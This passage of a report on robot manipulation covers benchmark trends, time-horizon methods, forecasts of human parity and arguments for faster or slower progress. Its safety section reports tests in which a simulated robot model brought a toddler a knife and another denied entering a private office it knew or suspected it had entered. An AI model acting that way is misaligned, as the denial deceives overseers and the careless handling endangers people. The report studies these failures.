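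An early sign of acceleration can be right even when it rests on little data. METR's first software study suggested a speedup in 2024 based on only six data points, and its next update also found faster growth (*METR Time Horizons*, 2026). The post predicts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of AI companies' computing budgets and has less room to grow. Robot training could also bring a speedup followed by a slowdown. If the companies have only recently begun training language models to control robots, as Playground believes, the first gains may be the easiest.

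The leaders also changed from VLAs to coding agents, so the trend line combines two kinds of technology. Playground found that dedicated robot models were still improving at the slower two-year rate. But the change can't explain all of the acceleration, because the leader's odds rose only from roughly 11:1 to 17:1 when GPT-6 Astra took the lead in September. The much larger rise came two months later, when newer language models replaced older ones.

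Coding agents also haven't improved every skill equally. Their strengths on RoboColiseum were instruction following and spatial understanding, not general manipulation. A combined rating can rise because of those strengths while dexterity improves more slowly.

Changing benchmarks can also cause errors. Artificial Analysis released its simulated humanoid test two days after Playground published its analysis, and Robots' Last Exam opened to the public three days after that, according to 新浪科技. When policies are tested on different benchmarks, an index has to compare them indirectly, and the comparison may be misleading if the benchmarks test different skills.

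Finally, the odds that one policy outscores another don't measure how much more skilled it is. A policy that scored 12% on every benchmark would always outscore one that scored 10%, so its odds could be enormous even though both usually fail. The index also has no human reference, so no rating on it corresponds to human parity.

A better check is to compare the same two models on the same tasks. According to 量子位, XDOF ran the Ember-0 trials on six robot stations in parallel and weighted all tasks equally. 中财网's *GPT-6.2 Astra能力跃升 具身智能商业化加速* (2026) reports that the score on AA-Robotics, Artificial Analysis' test with physical arms, rose from 69 to 79.

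| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Rise in odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Odds of outscoring π0 | 17 to 1 | 104 to 1 | 6.2-fold |
| Ember-0 success rate | 19.6% | 41.2% | 2.9-fold |
| AA-Robotics score | 69 | 79 | 1.7-fold |

The AA-Robotics figure is rough because a score that includes partial credit doesn't convert exactly into odds. The newer model also did better in both physical tests, though the improvement was smaller than on the index. Ember-0's odds of success doubled in about seven weeks, which is strong evidence of a large gain between these two models but weak evidence that such gains will continue.

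### The share of tasks above 80%

Playground also reports a measure that is easier to interpret. On five benchmarks that it has tracked since January 2025, it calculates the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. That share increased from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. The average gain rose from less than one percentage point a month to six.

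This is better evidence of the acceleration than the index is, because the set of benchmarks didn't change and the measure doesn't depend on a rival's score. Its weakness is that a task counts only once it reaches 80%. Ten tasks that rose from 75% to 80% would add as much to the share as ten that rose from 5% to 80%, while a task that rose from 5% to 75% would add nothing. If many tasks were just below 80% in August, a modest improvement could have been enough for all of them to count.

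Even after the jump, the best policy fell short of 80% on more than half of the tasks.

### Playground's one-year projection

On the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, the test of language models on physical robots, the top model succeeds about one time in ten. Playground projects that if the pace since September continues for a year, the top system will succeed about nine times in ten. At the two-year pace, it would succeed about a quarter of the time.

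These projections don't apply the index's growth directly to the success rate. Doubling every five weeks for a year would multiply the index odds by about 1,350 (2^10.4). If the odds of success on the hardest tasks rose that much from 1/9 (a 10% success rate), the success rate would be over 99%. Playground's projected success rate of 90% requires the odds to rise only 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9. Its slower projection requires a threefold rise in the odds of success, while the index odds would rise about fivefold.

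Both projections roughly fit a simple rule:

**rise in odds of success ≈ (rise in index odds)^0.6**

Ember-0 provides some independent support for this rule. Between the two Astra models, the index odds rose 6.2-fold, so the rule predicts a 3.0-fold rise in the odds of success. On Ember-0, the odds of success rose 2.9-fold. This is only one comparison on a different set of tasks, but it suggests the conversion is reasonable. The assumed pace is much more doubtful, because Playground extrapolates about 11 weeks of data over a full year.

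The table shows how much the result depends on that pace. The projected success rate in the three-month row follows from the rule above, and the others come from Playground.

| Index odds double every | Rise in index odds after a year | Success rate on the hardest tasks | Time per completed task | Cost per completed task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (November 2026) | – | 10% | 30 minutes | $115 |
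| Five months | 5-fold | 25% | 12 minutes | $46 |
| Three months | 16-fold | 37% | 8 minutes | $31 |
| Five weeks | 1,350-fold | 90% | 3 minutes | $13 |

The lower costs come entirely from fewer failures. If every attempt costs the same, then:

**cost per completed task = cost per attempt / success rate**

At a 10% success rate, $115 per completed task means $11.50 per attempt. If each attempt costs the same at a 90% success rate, a completed task costs $11.50 / 0.9, or $12.78. Playground's figure of about $12 differs slightly because its "one in ten" is rounded. The time per completed task also falls because fewer attempts fail, although the robot doesn't move any faster.

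Changes in how people use the model could affect the cost even more. NVIDIA tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboLab-120, a set of simulated tasks, and the best setup succeeded 74.8% of the time at $36.40 per success. A simpler setup succeeded 66.3% of the time at $1.96 per success, about 95% less, according to 数码选购课's *单任务要花36美元成本，OpenAI这机器人路线能走通吗？* (2026). If a task tolerated more failures, a company could therefore cut costs without waiting for a better model.

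### METR's comparison across domains

Unlike Playground's index, which compares policies with each other, METR's time horizon compares AI systems with people. In 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared time horizons in software with those in mathematics, science questions, computer use, driving and other kinds of work.

Most of these benchmarks publish only overall scores, so METR couldn't always see how success fell as tasks got longer. In those cases it assumed the same slope as in its software tests and worked out which time horizon would produce the overall score. It then fitted a line to the record-setting models. This makes individual horizons rough, and METR warns readers to treat any single benchmark's result as noisy.

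In software, science questions and mathematics contests, horizons were typically between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. On tests where a model operates a computer by looking at web pages or a screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. One of these tests, OSWorld, offers a parallel to robot manipulation. In a sample of 550 failures, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the model had planned the steps correctly. Horizons on OSWorld were about two years behind those in software, so poor physical accuracy made horizons shorter without obviously slowing their growth.

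Driving was the main physical task in the comparison, and it improved much more slowly. METR used crowdsourced records of how far Teslas went before a driver took over from the Full Self-Driving software, and converted the distances into time at typical speeds. If takeovers happen at a constant rate, with an average of *k* minutes between them, the chance of driving for *t* minutes without one is e^(−t/k). This equals 50% when:

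**t = k × ln 2 ≈ 0.69k**

A car that averaged an hour between takeovers would have a horizon of about 42 minutes. Tesla's horizon grew by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling every 20 months. METR notes that drivers may use the software only where they expect it to work. It also notes that Waymo, which didn't publish the necessary data, was probably far ahead. The slow trend may therefore describe Tesla's progress better than progress in physical work generally.

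METR had little data on manipulation. It used 18 tasks from RLBench, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, and assumed that a person would need as long for each task as its recorded demonstration took. The demonstrations show a robot arm, so they could take much longer than a person would by hand. METR also listed RLBench among the benchmarks that needed results for individual tasks, to test whether longer tasks were harder. METR's comparison therefore helps little in estimating a growth rate for dexterity.

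The rates it did find differ widely. A horizon that doubles every 20 months grows about 1.5-fold in a year, while one that doubles every four months grows eightfold. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

### Building a time horizon for manipulation

A manipulation horizon would need its own tasks and human times. One way to build it would be as follows:

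1. Choose 100 or more tasks that take people from one second to an hour, with several kinds of manipulation at every length. Keep some of the layouts secret.
2. Time several skilled people doing each task with bare hands, and record how often they fail. In its software tests, METR generally gives people the same instructions and tools as the AI system.
3. Time expert teleoperators on the same tasks. Their results would show which tasks the robot's hardware can do, and would give a second human reference.
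4. Run each policy at least ten times per task from matched starting layouts. Any intervention counts as a failure.
5. Fit METR's S-shaped curve and report the 50% and 80% horizons, separately for skills such as folding and precise insertion.
6. Keep the tasks fixed and retest an older policy with each new one, to catch changes in the equipment.

The second and third steps matter because the choice of person can change the result severalfold. In PhAIL's bin-picking test, π0.5 ran for an average of four minutes between failures or requests for help and moved 64 items an hour, or about 4.3 items per failure. A teleoperator would move that many in 47 seconds, and a person using bare hands in 12. If failures happen at a constant rate, multiplying these times by ln 2 gives a 50% horizon of 32 seconds of a teleoperator's work, or 8 seconds of bare-handed work. The same calculation gives 2.8 minutes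 of the robot's own working time, which shouldn't be reported as its horizon.

Because the horizon leaves out the robot's speed, the benchmark should report throughput as well.

### Why human task length may be a poor guide

A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for robots. METR checks this with β, the slope of its success curve. It considers the link too weak to use if β is below 0.25 for most models, which means that doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by less than 28%. METR found a link this weak for questions about videos, where models did almost as well with long videos as with short ones.

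Manipulation could fail the same test. A person can put a block in a bowl or fit a round puzzle piece in a couple of seconds, but GPT-6 Astra's success rates were 95% and 10%. The odds of success are 19 for the first task and 0.11 for the second, a 171-fold difference. With METR's typical β of 0.6, length alone could explain that difference only if one task took about 380 times as long as the other:

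**2^(ln(171) / 0.6) ≈ 380**

If placing the block takes a person two seconds, fitting the puzzle piece would have to take almost 13 minutes. The puzzle piece is hard because it has to fit, not because the task takes a long time.

Physical Intelligence relates this mismatch to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy can be hard for machines, and the reverse. People have so much practice with their hands that the time they take on a task doesn't show how difficult the control problem is. 新智元 reported that in another RoboColiseum test, a language model recognized a pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it with both hands after a hint to hold the handles. A person takes the same few seconds with or without the hint.

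Task length should work better when a long job repeats one short step. If a robot folds each towel correctly 99% of the time and failures are independent, it has a 50% chance of folding 69 in a row. If a person takes 20 seconds per towel, the robot's horizon would be 23 minutes. But the same robot might be unable to cap a pen, which takes a person two seconds. A benchmark full of repetitive tasks could therefore give a long horizon to a robot with very narrow skills.

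Some skills have a more direct measure of difficulty. For inserting parts, a trendline could show the tightest ManipulationNet clearance at which robots succeed half the time. For tasks with no obvious physical scale, evaluators could estimate difficulty from the results of many policies, as RoboColosseum does, and include people in the same trials. They could then use human times to compare speed rather than to estimate difficulty.

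## Estimating when robots will match people

Robots will match people at some tasks sooner than at others. They already do at one factory station, if the battery maker CATL's claims are accurate, but no robot can do a household's laundry from start to finish. A trendline can still give the date when robots would reach a particular success rate on a particular test if progress continued at a specified pace.

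### Dates from Playground's projections

On the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, the best language model succeeds in about 10% of attempts, which is odds of 1/9. A 99% success rate is odds of 99, so the rise needed is:

**99 / (1/9) = 891, and log₂(891) ≈ 9.8 doublings**

In Playground's fast projection, the success rate rises from 10% to 90% in a year, which is an 81-fold rise in the odds of success, or one doubling every eight weeks. In the slow projection, it rises from 10% to 25%, which is a threefold rise in the odds, or one doubling every 7.6 months. Playground's index grows faster than either projection, but it measures the odds of outscoring an old policy, not of finishing a task.

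The table starts from November 2026. The middle column assumes six months at the fast pace, followed by the slow pace. This could happen if the first gains from training language models on robots are the easiest.

| Success rate on the hardest tasks | Fast pace | Fast for six months, then slow | Slow pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Mid-2027 | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| 90% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 | Late 2030 |
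| 99% | Mid-2028 | Mid-2031 | Early 2033 |
| 99.9% | Late 2028 | Late 2033 | Early 2035 |

The estimate depends much less on the starting success rate than on the pace of improvement. If the model's true success rate is 5% instead of 10%, it needs about one more doubling, which adds two months at the fast pace and eight at the slow one.

The calculation also assumes that the odds keep doubling at the same pace near 100%, where each doubling removes about half of the remaining failures. That may be too optimistic. When a robot fails once in 100 attempts, developers have to run about 100 trials to see one failure, and the last failures may have little in common. Confirming the result would also take a larger test. RoboDojo-RC's Tier 1 has 120 trials, and even a perfect score would support only the claim that the success rate is at least 97.5%.

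These dates cover success on one test, but not speed, transfer, hardware or deployment. Suppose a person can do the same task in 15 seconds and earns $20 an hour. If the robot needs about three minutes and $12 in model fees per attempt, it would take 12 times as long, and those fees alone would be more than 140 times the person's wages for the task. The robot might also fail in a different room or wear out its gripper in a month.

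### Forecasts about physical work

Forecasts that name a physical task are easier to check than general predictions about robots. The forecasting site Metaculus combines people's estimates of when an event will happen. Its question *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) covers a robot sold to the public that can change a baby's diaper reliably, safely and without help. Related questions cover a reliable general household robot and a machine that matches a kindergartner at building with LEGO. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* is about one that can learn new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000. Traders have also bet on *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, a prediction market that requires a robot to do household chores very reliably before 2030.

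People who build robots have given their own estimates. 24 Kanal's *Опитування SoftServe показало, коли роботи стануть частиною повсякденного життя* (2026) reports a survey of 61 robotics specialists at the software company SoftServe. International Business Times' *Unitree Founder Says Humanoid Robots May Take a Decade* (2026) gives the view of Wang Xingxing, whose company makes humanoids.

| Event | Who answered | When | Forecast |
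| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine matches a kindergartner at LEGO | 219 Metaculus forecasters | October 2025 | March 2027 (range: April 2025 to January 2030) |
| Reliable, general household robot | 53 Metaculus forecasters | October 2025 | August 2032 (range: April 2029 to June 2038) |
| Reliable, general household robot before 2030 | Prediction market traders | January and December 2025 | 67%, then 49% |
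| General-purpose robot under $20,000 that learns from video, before 2030 | 112 Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | 74% |
| Diaper-changing robot on sale | 18 Metaculus forecasters | October 2025 | July 2041 |
| Robots a normal part of daily life | 61 SoftServe specialists | October 2026 | 85% expect it to take at least 5 to 10 years |
| Truly versatile humanoids | Unitree's founder | August 2026 | 5 to 10 years if development is slow |

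Much of the spread comes from how the questions were worded. Forecasters expected the diaper-changing robot nine years later than the general household robot, perhaps because the household robot doesn't have to handle a baby, though there were only 18 forecasters. The $20,000 question includes a price but no success rate, so a robot that learned many chores and did them badly might qualify.

Even similar questions can get different forecasts. Metaculus' range for the household robot implied about a 30% chance before 2030, if the range covers the middle half of the forecast, as Metaculus ranges usually do. Two months later, traders put the chance at 49% on a similar question.

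Forecasts can also change quickly. Metaculus's probability for the $20,000 robot rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% nine months later. All the Metaculus and market figures predate September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra took the lead on robot benchmarks, so current forecasts could give earlier dates.

The SoftServe survey is more recent, but it doesn't estimate when robots will match human dexterity. According to 24 Kanal, companies sold almost 34.2 million consumer service robots in 2025, a category that includes vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers. The specialists expected cleaning and gardening machines to become common first, and neither needs skilled hands.

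Robot companies gain customers and investors when people expect robots soon. The chief executive of Neura Robotics predicted that robots would take over every physical task within two to five years, according to Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task*. Wang's estimate is more informative because predicting a longer wait does not help Unitree sell humanoids.

Large expert surveys provide little information about physical work. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The median expert expected AI to assist in 18% of US work hours by 2030, but computer work alone could account for that. According to *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the average expert also predicted that 23% of the panel would say AI in 2030 most closely matched a "rapid" progress scenario. This is a forecast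 of other experts' opinions, so it should not be read as a 23% probability of rapid progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, gives later forecasts from the same panel. The milestone was AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which excludes jobs such as plumbing and nursing. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent forecasting record, in 2047.

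Older surveys are mainly of historical interest. The Star's *Robots could soon be able to take care of these household tasks* (2023) reports that AI experts expected robots to be able to do 39% of domestic tasks by 2033, averaged over 17 kinds of task. These included grocery shopping, which a household can largely automate by ordering online, so the average could rise a long way even if no robot could load a dishwasher.

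### The record of past predictions

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a December paper from Anthropic and its fellows program, collects published predictions of when household or general-purpose robots would arrive. It plots them under the title "Robotics is always about a decade away." In 1983, TIME quoted a Wall Street analyst who thought personal robots were ten years from having a real market. In 2005, South Korea's information minister predicted that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020.

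The record of past predictions is a good reason to distrust a confident forecast that general household robots are ten years away, especially if its only support is an impressive demonstration. But the record can't show that present forecasts are wrong. Because these robots don't exist yet, every prediction whose date has passed must have been too early. A prediction made in 1983 that they would arrive in 2060 may turn out to be too pessimistic, but nobody can score it yet. Some of the predictions on the plot are also for future dates.

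The collection may not be representative either, since bold predictions get more press coverage than cautious ones. The older forecasts also concerned different technology. The analyst in 1983 knew nothing about neural networks that could control a robot they had never trained on.

Forecasts about software have recently erred in the other direction. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions made in mid-January, and by early March the one about the time horizon on software tasks already looked too conservative. Robots now use the same language models, so both forecasting records are relevant. Robots could improve as unexpectedly fast as coding did if software is the main obstacle to dexterity, but the long history of missed dates for robots is a better guide if the main obstacles are hands and physical testing.

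### The case for faster progress

Vedder thinks robots will develop as language models did. Language models first learned by imitating text, which left them prone to confident mistakes. From about 2024, developers added large amounts of reinforcement learning, and the models became much more reliable at mathematics and code. Vedder thinks today's robot policies are at the imitation stage and expects reinforcement learning to make them reliable too.

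Developers would recreate real scenes in a physics simulator, let the policy practice there by trial and error, and then move it back to the robot. This has already worked for walking. In AIhub's *Are humanoids the future of embodied AI?* (2026), Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin says that most modern humanoids use learned walking controllers, and that simulation training is one cause of the sudden improvement of robots at RoboCup, a soccer competition. This year's event had 55 humanoid teams, and robots could play without people following them around.

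Handling objects is harder to simulate than walking because fingers touch cloth, cables and tight-fitting parts, which simulators reproduce poorly, while feet mostly touch the ground. Tang and colleagues' simulation-trained model succeeded in 60% of physical trials, which is encouraging, but the results cover only two tasks.

General language models could speed up progress even if robot training doesn't improve. When an AI company makes its model better at recognizing objects or correcting mistakes, robots can benefit without any new robot data. But general models have improved most at following instructions and understanding space, and less at physical skill.

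Robot companies are also buying much more data. *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) describes the humanoid maker Figure's plan to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. After one month, Figure's success rate on chores had reportedly risen sixfold. How much that matters depends on the starting rate, since a rise from 1% to 6% and a rise from 15% to 90% are both sixfold. Even with more footage, video shows only how a hand moved, not how hard it pressed.

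Coding agents can help by doing more of the research and by writing control programs, including ones that run without the model's delays. But somebody still has to test the results on a robot. If programming takes half of a development cycle and physical testing takes the other half, making the programming instant would only double the pace.

### The case for slower progress

Newman argues that a useful robot has to overcome many obstacles at once, most of which a demonstration can avoid. Besides needing good enough hands and touch sensors, a general-purpose robot has to make sense of a crowded shelf, decide what to do about a stuck bolt or a child running into the kitchen, and know where a particular household keeps its supplies. In a nursing home, it might have to judge whether a resident's uneven step is normal or the start of a fall.

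One reply is that some of these obstacles will last longer than others. Newman agrees that language models are making great progress in planning and common sense, and notes that wheels reduce the problems of balance and strength. Cameras have also replaced touch in some tasks that seemed to need it, such as turning a key.

The hands themselves are harder to improve with AI. Even the leading commercial hands are rated for only a month or two of warehouse work. Better software might reduce the strain on the fingers, but the maker would still have to build a stronger hand and run it for millions of cycles.

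The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, is skeptical mainly because of rare failures. In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, Brooks (2025) offers a rule from his career that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration to become cheap and work 99.9% of the time. By this rule, each further nine, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, takes another ten years.

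Each additional nine of reliability raises the odds of success about tenfold, or 3.3 doublings, so Brooks's rule implies that the odds double every three years. Playground's slow projection implies that they double every 7.6 months. The two rates measure different things, because Brooks includes the time needed to cut costs and learn a product's limits, but the difference is still large.

Amazon's experience supports Brooks's rule. Ten years after the first Amazon Picking Challenge, the company's picking robots succeeded in 90.9% of attempts. But the rule comes from a period when engineers had to improve each robot product largely on its own. If one general model can improve performance on thousands of tasks at once, each task may no longer need a separate decade of work. As of late 2026, it is too early to know whether this will happen, because recent gains have mostly been from low success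 rates to moderate ones.

Brooks also says newcomers mistakenly treat robotics as a matter of choosing motions, when the real problem is deciding what forces to apply and when. Dexterity at just 10% of the human level comes second to last on the list of developing capabilities in the same 2025 talk.

Safety problems could delay robots that are otherwise good enough. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were described in writing, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The team designed the situations to provoke failures, so these aren't everyday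 rates, but the results show that good behavior in text may not carry over to a robot.

A weakness of simulated safety tests is that the model may not treat the scene as real. In *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a test of household hazards, agents often treated a baby as a doll and continued with the task unless their instructions said that everything was real.

Serious accidents would have to be very rare, and showing that they are takes a lot of evidence. To support a claim of fewer than one injury in 100,000 chores, robots would have to do about 300,000 chores without an injury. A thousand robots doing 20 chores a day could do that many in 15 days, but only once they were already working in homes. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine humanoids fetching drinks and laundry in a care home in 2036, and write that this future will remain fiction without robot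 safety.

Finally, a robot can match people at a task and still cost too much to use. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for just 0.3% of all job tasks. If prices fall as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Mass production could bring prices down sooner. Faster robots would also help, since doubling a robot's speed halves the equipment cost of each finished item.

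The same research found that robots have learned to do about 2% of the remaining physical work each year. At that rate, it would take 34 years to halve the work that remains, so five-week doublings on an index may not quickly change the economy. But the 2% rate is an average over 50 years, nearly all of them before the current models.

Measures of exposure can't by themselves show when robots will match people. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) rates 774 occupations by how closely the abilities they require relate to what robots do. The paper recommends treating the ratings as an upper bound because they don't account for readiness, cost or adoption.

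### Estimates for three settings

The estimates below are judgments that start from the conditional dates for 99% success and add time for whatever each setting requires beyond that. Each range should have about an 80% chance of containing the date.

| Setting | Standard for parity | Middle estimate | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed industrial station | Matches a trained worker's daily output, errors and damage in most repetitive handling jobs, after months of preparation | 2029 | 2027–2034 |
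| Varied workplace | Matches a trained worker's success rate and speed in most manual tasks, with objects and layouts that change daily | 2033 | 2029–2042 |
| Unfamiliar home | Does ordinary chores as reliably and safely as an adult in a home it has never seen, taking up to three times as long | 2034 | 2030–2045 |

In this estimate, robots match people first at **fixed industrial stations**, because a company can adapt the station to the robot, which then rarely has to transfer its skills to new settings. The estimate covers most repetitive handling jobs, where damage, awkward items and worn-out robot hands still matter.

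The estimate would move earlier if robots matched workers in independent measurements that covered full shifts at many stations and included minutes of human help. It would also move earlier if robot hands lasted for millions of grasps. It should move later if Amazon's wider use of Vulcan in 2027 still leaves more than a quarter of the assigned picks to people.

Varied workplaces, such as repair shops and hospital wards, can't remove the difficult cases in advance. Anthropic found that robots could do little of the work in nursing and general repair even under tightly controlled conditions. Biswas says the idea of a humanoid replacing a worker assumes that functioning humanoids exist, which is "absolutely not the case" today. In the same discussion, Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol suggests that several specialized robots working together might provide the same range of abilities.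 If that works, a group of robots could match people in a workplace before any single robot does.

Robots' Last Exam would provide useful evidence for this estimate. Its developers opened the first ten workplaces to the public in November and invited others to help build more, according to 新浪科技. The estimate should move several years earlier if a model that now completes none of the jobs with the simulated robot's body completes most of them within a year, and physical trials show similar results. It should move later if scores keep rising on instructions and planning but stay near zero on fitting parts and using tools.

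**Unfamiliar home.** Homes need the most transfer, and usually nobody is around to fix mistakes. A robot that does 20 chores a day at 99% reliability fails about once every five days. At 99.9%, it fails about once every 50 days. That is probably acceptable if the failure is a dropped sock, but not if it is a knife left within a child's reach. The estimate is close to the one for workplaces only because its standard allows the robot to take three times as long as a person. Matching an adult's speed as well could take several more years.

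The dishwasher and laundry tasks from Artificial Analysis are a good early indicator because each trial takes place in a room the model hasn't seen. Reliable success on them would justify moving the estimate a little earlier. Moving it years earlier would require physical trials in dozens of unfamiliar homes, with every failure published. A serious injury could delay sales for years even if average performance kept improving. A success rate that stalled at around 95% could also delay sales for years.
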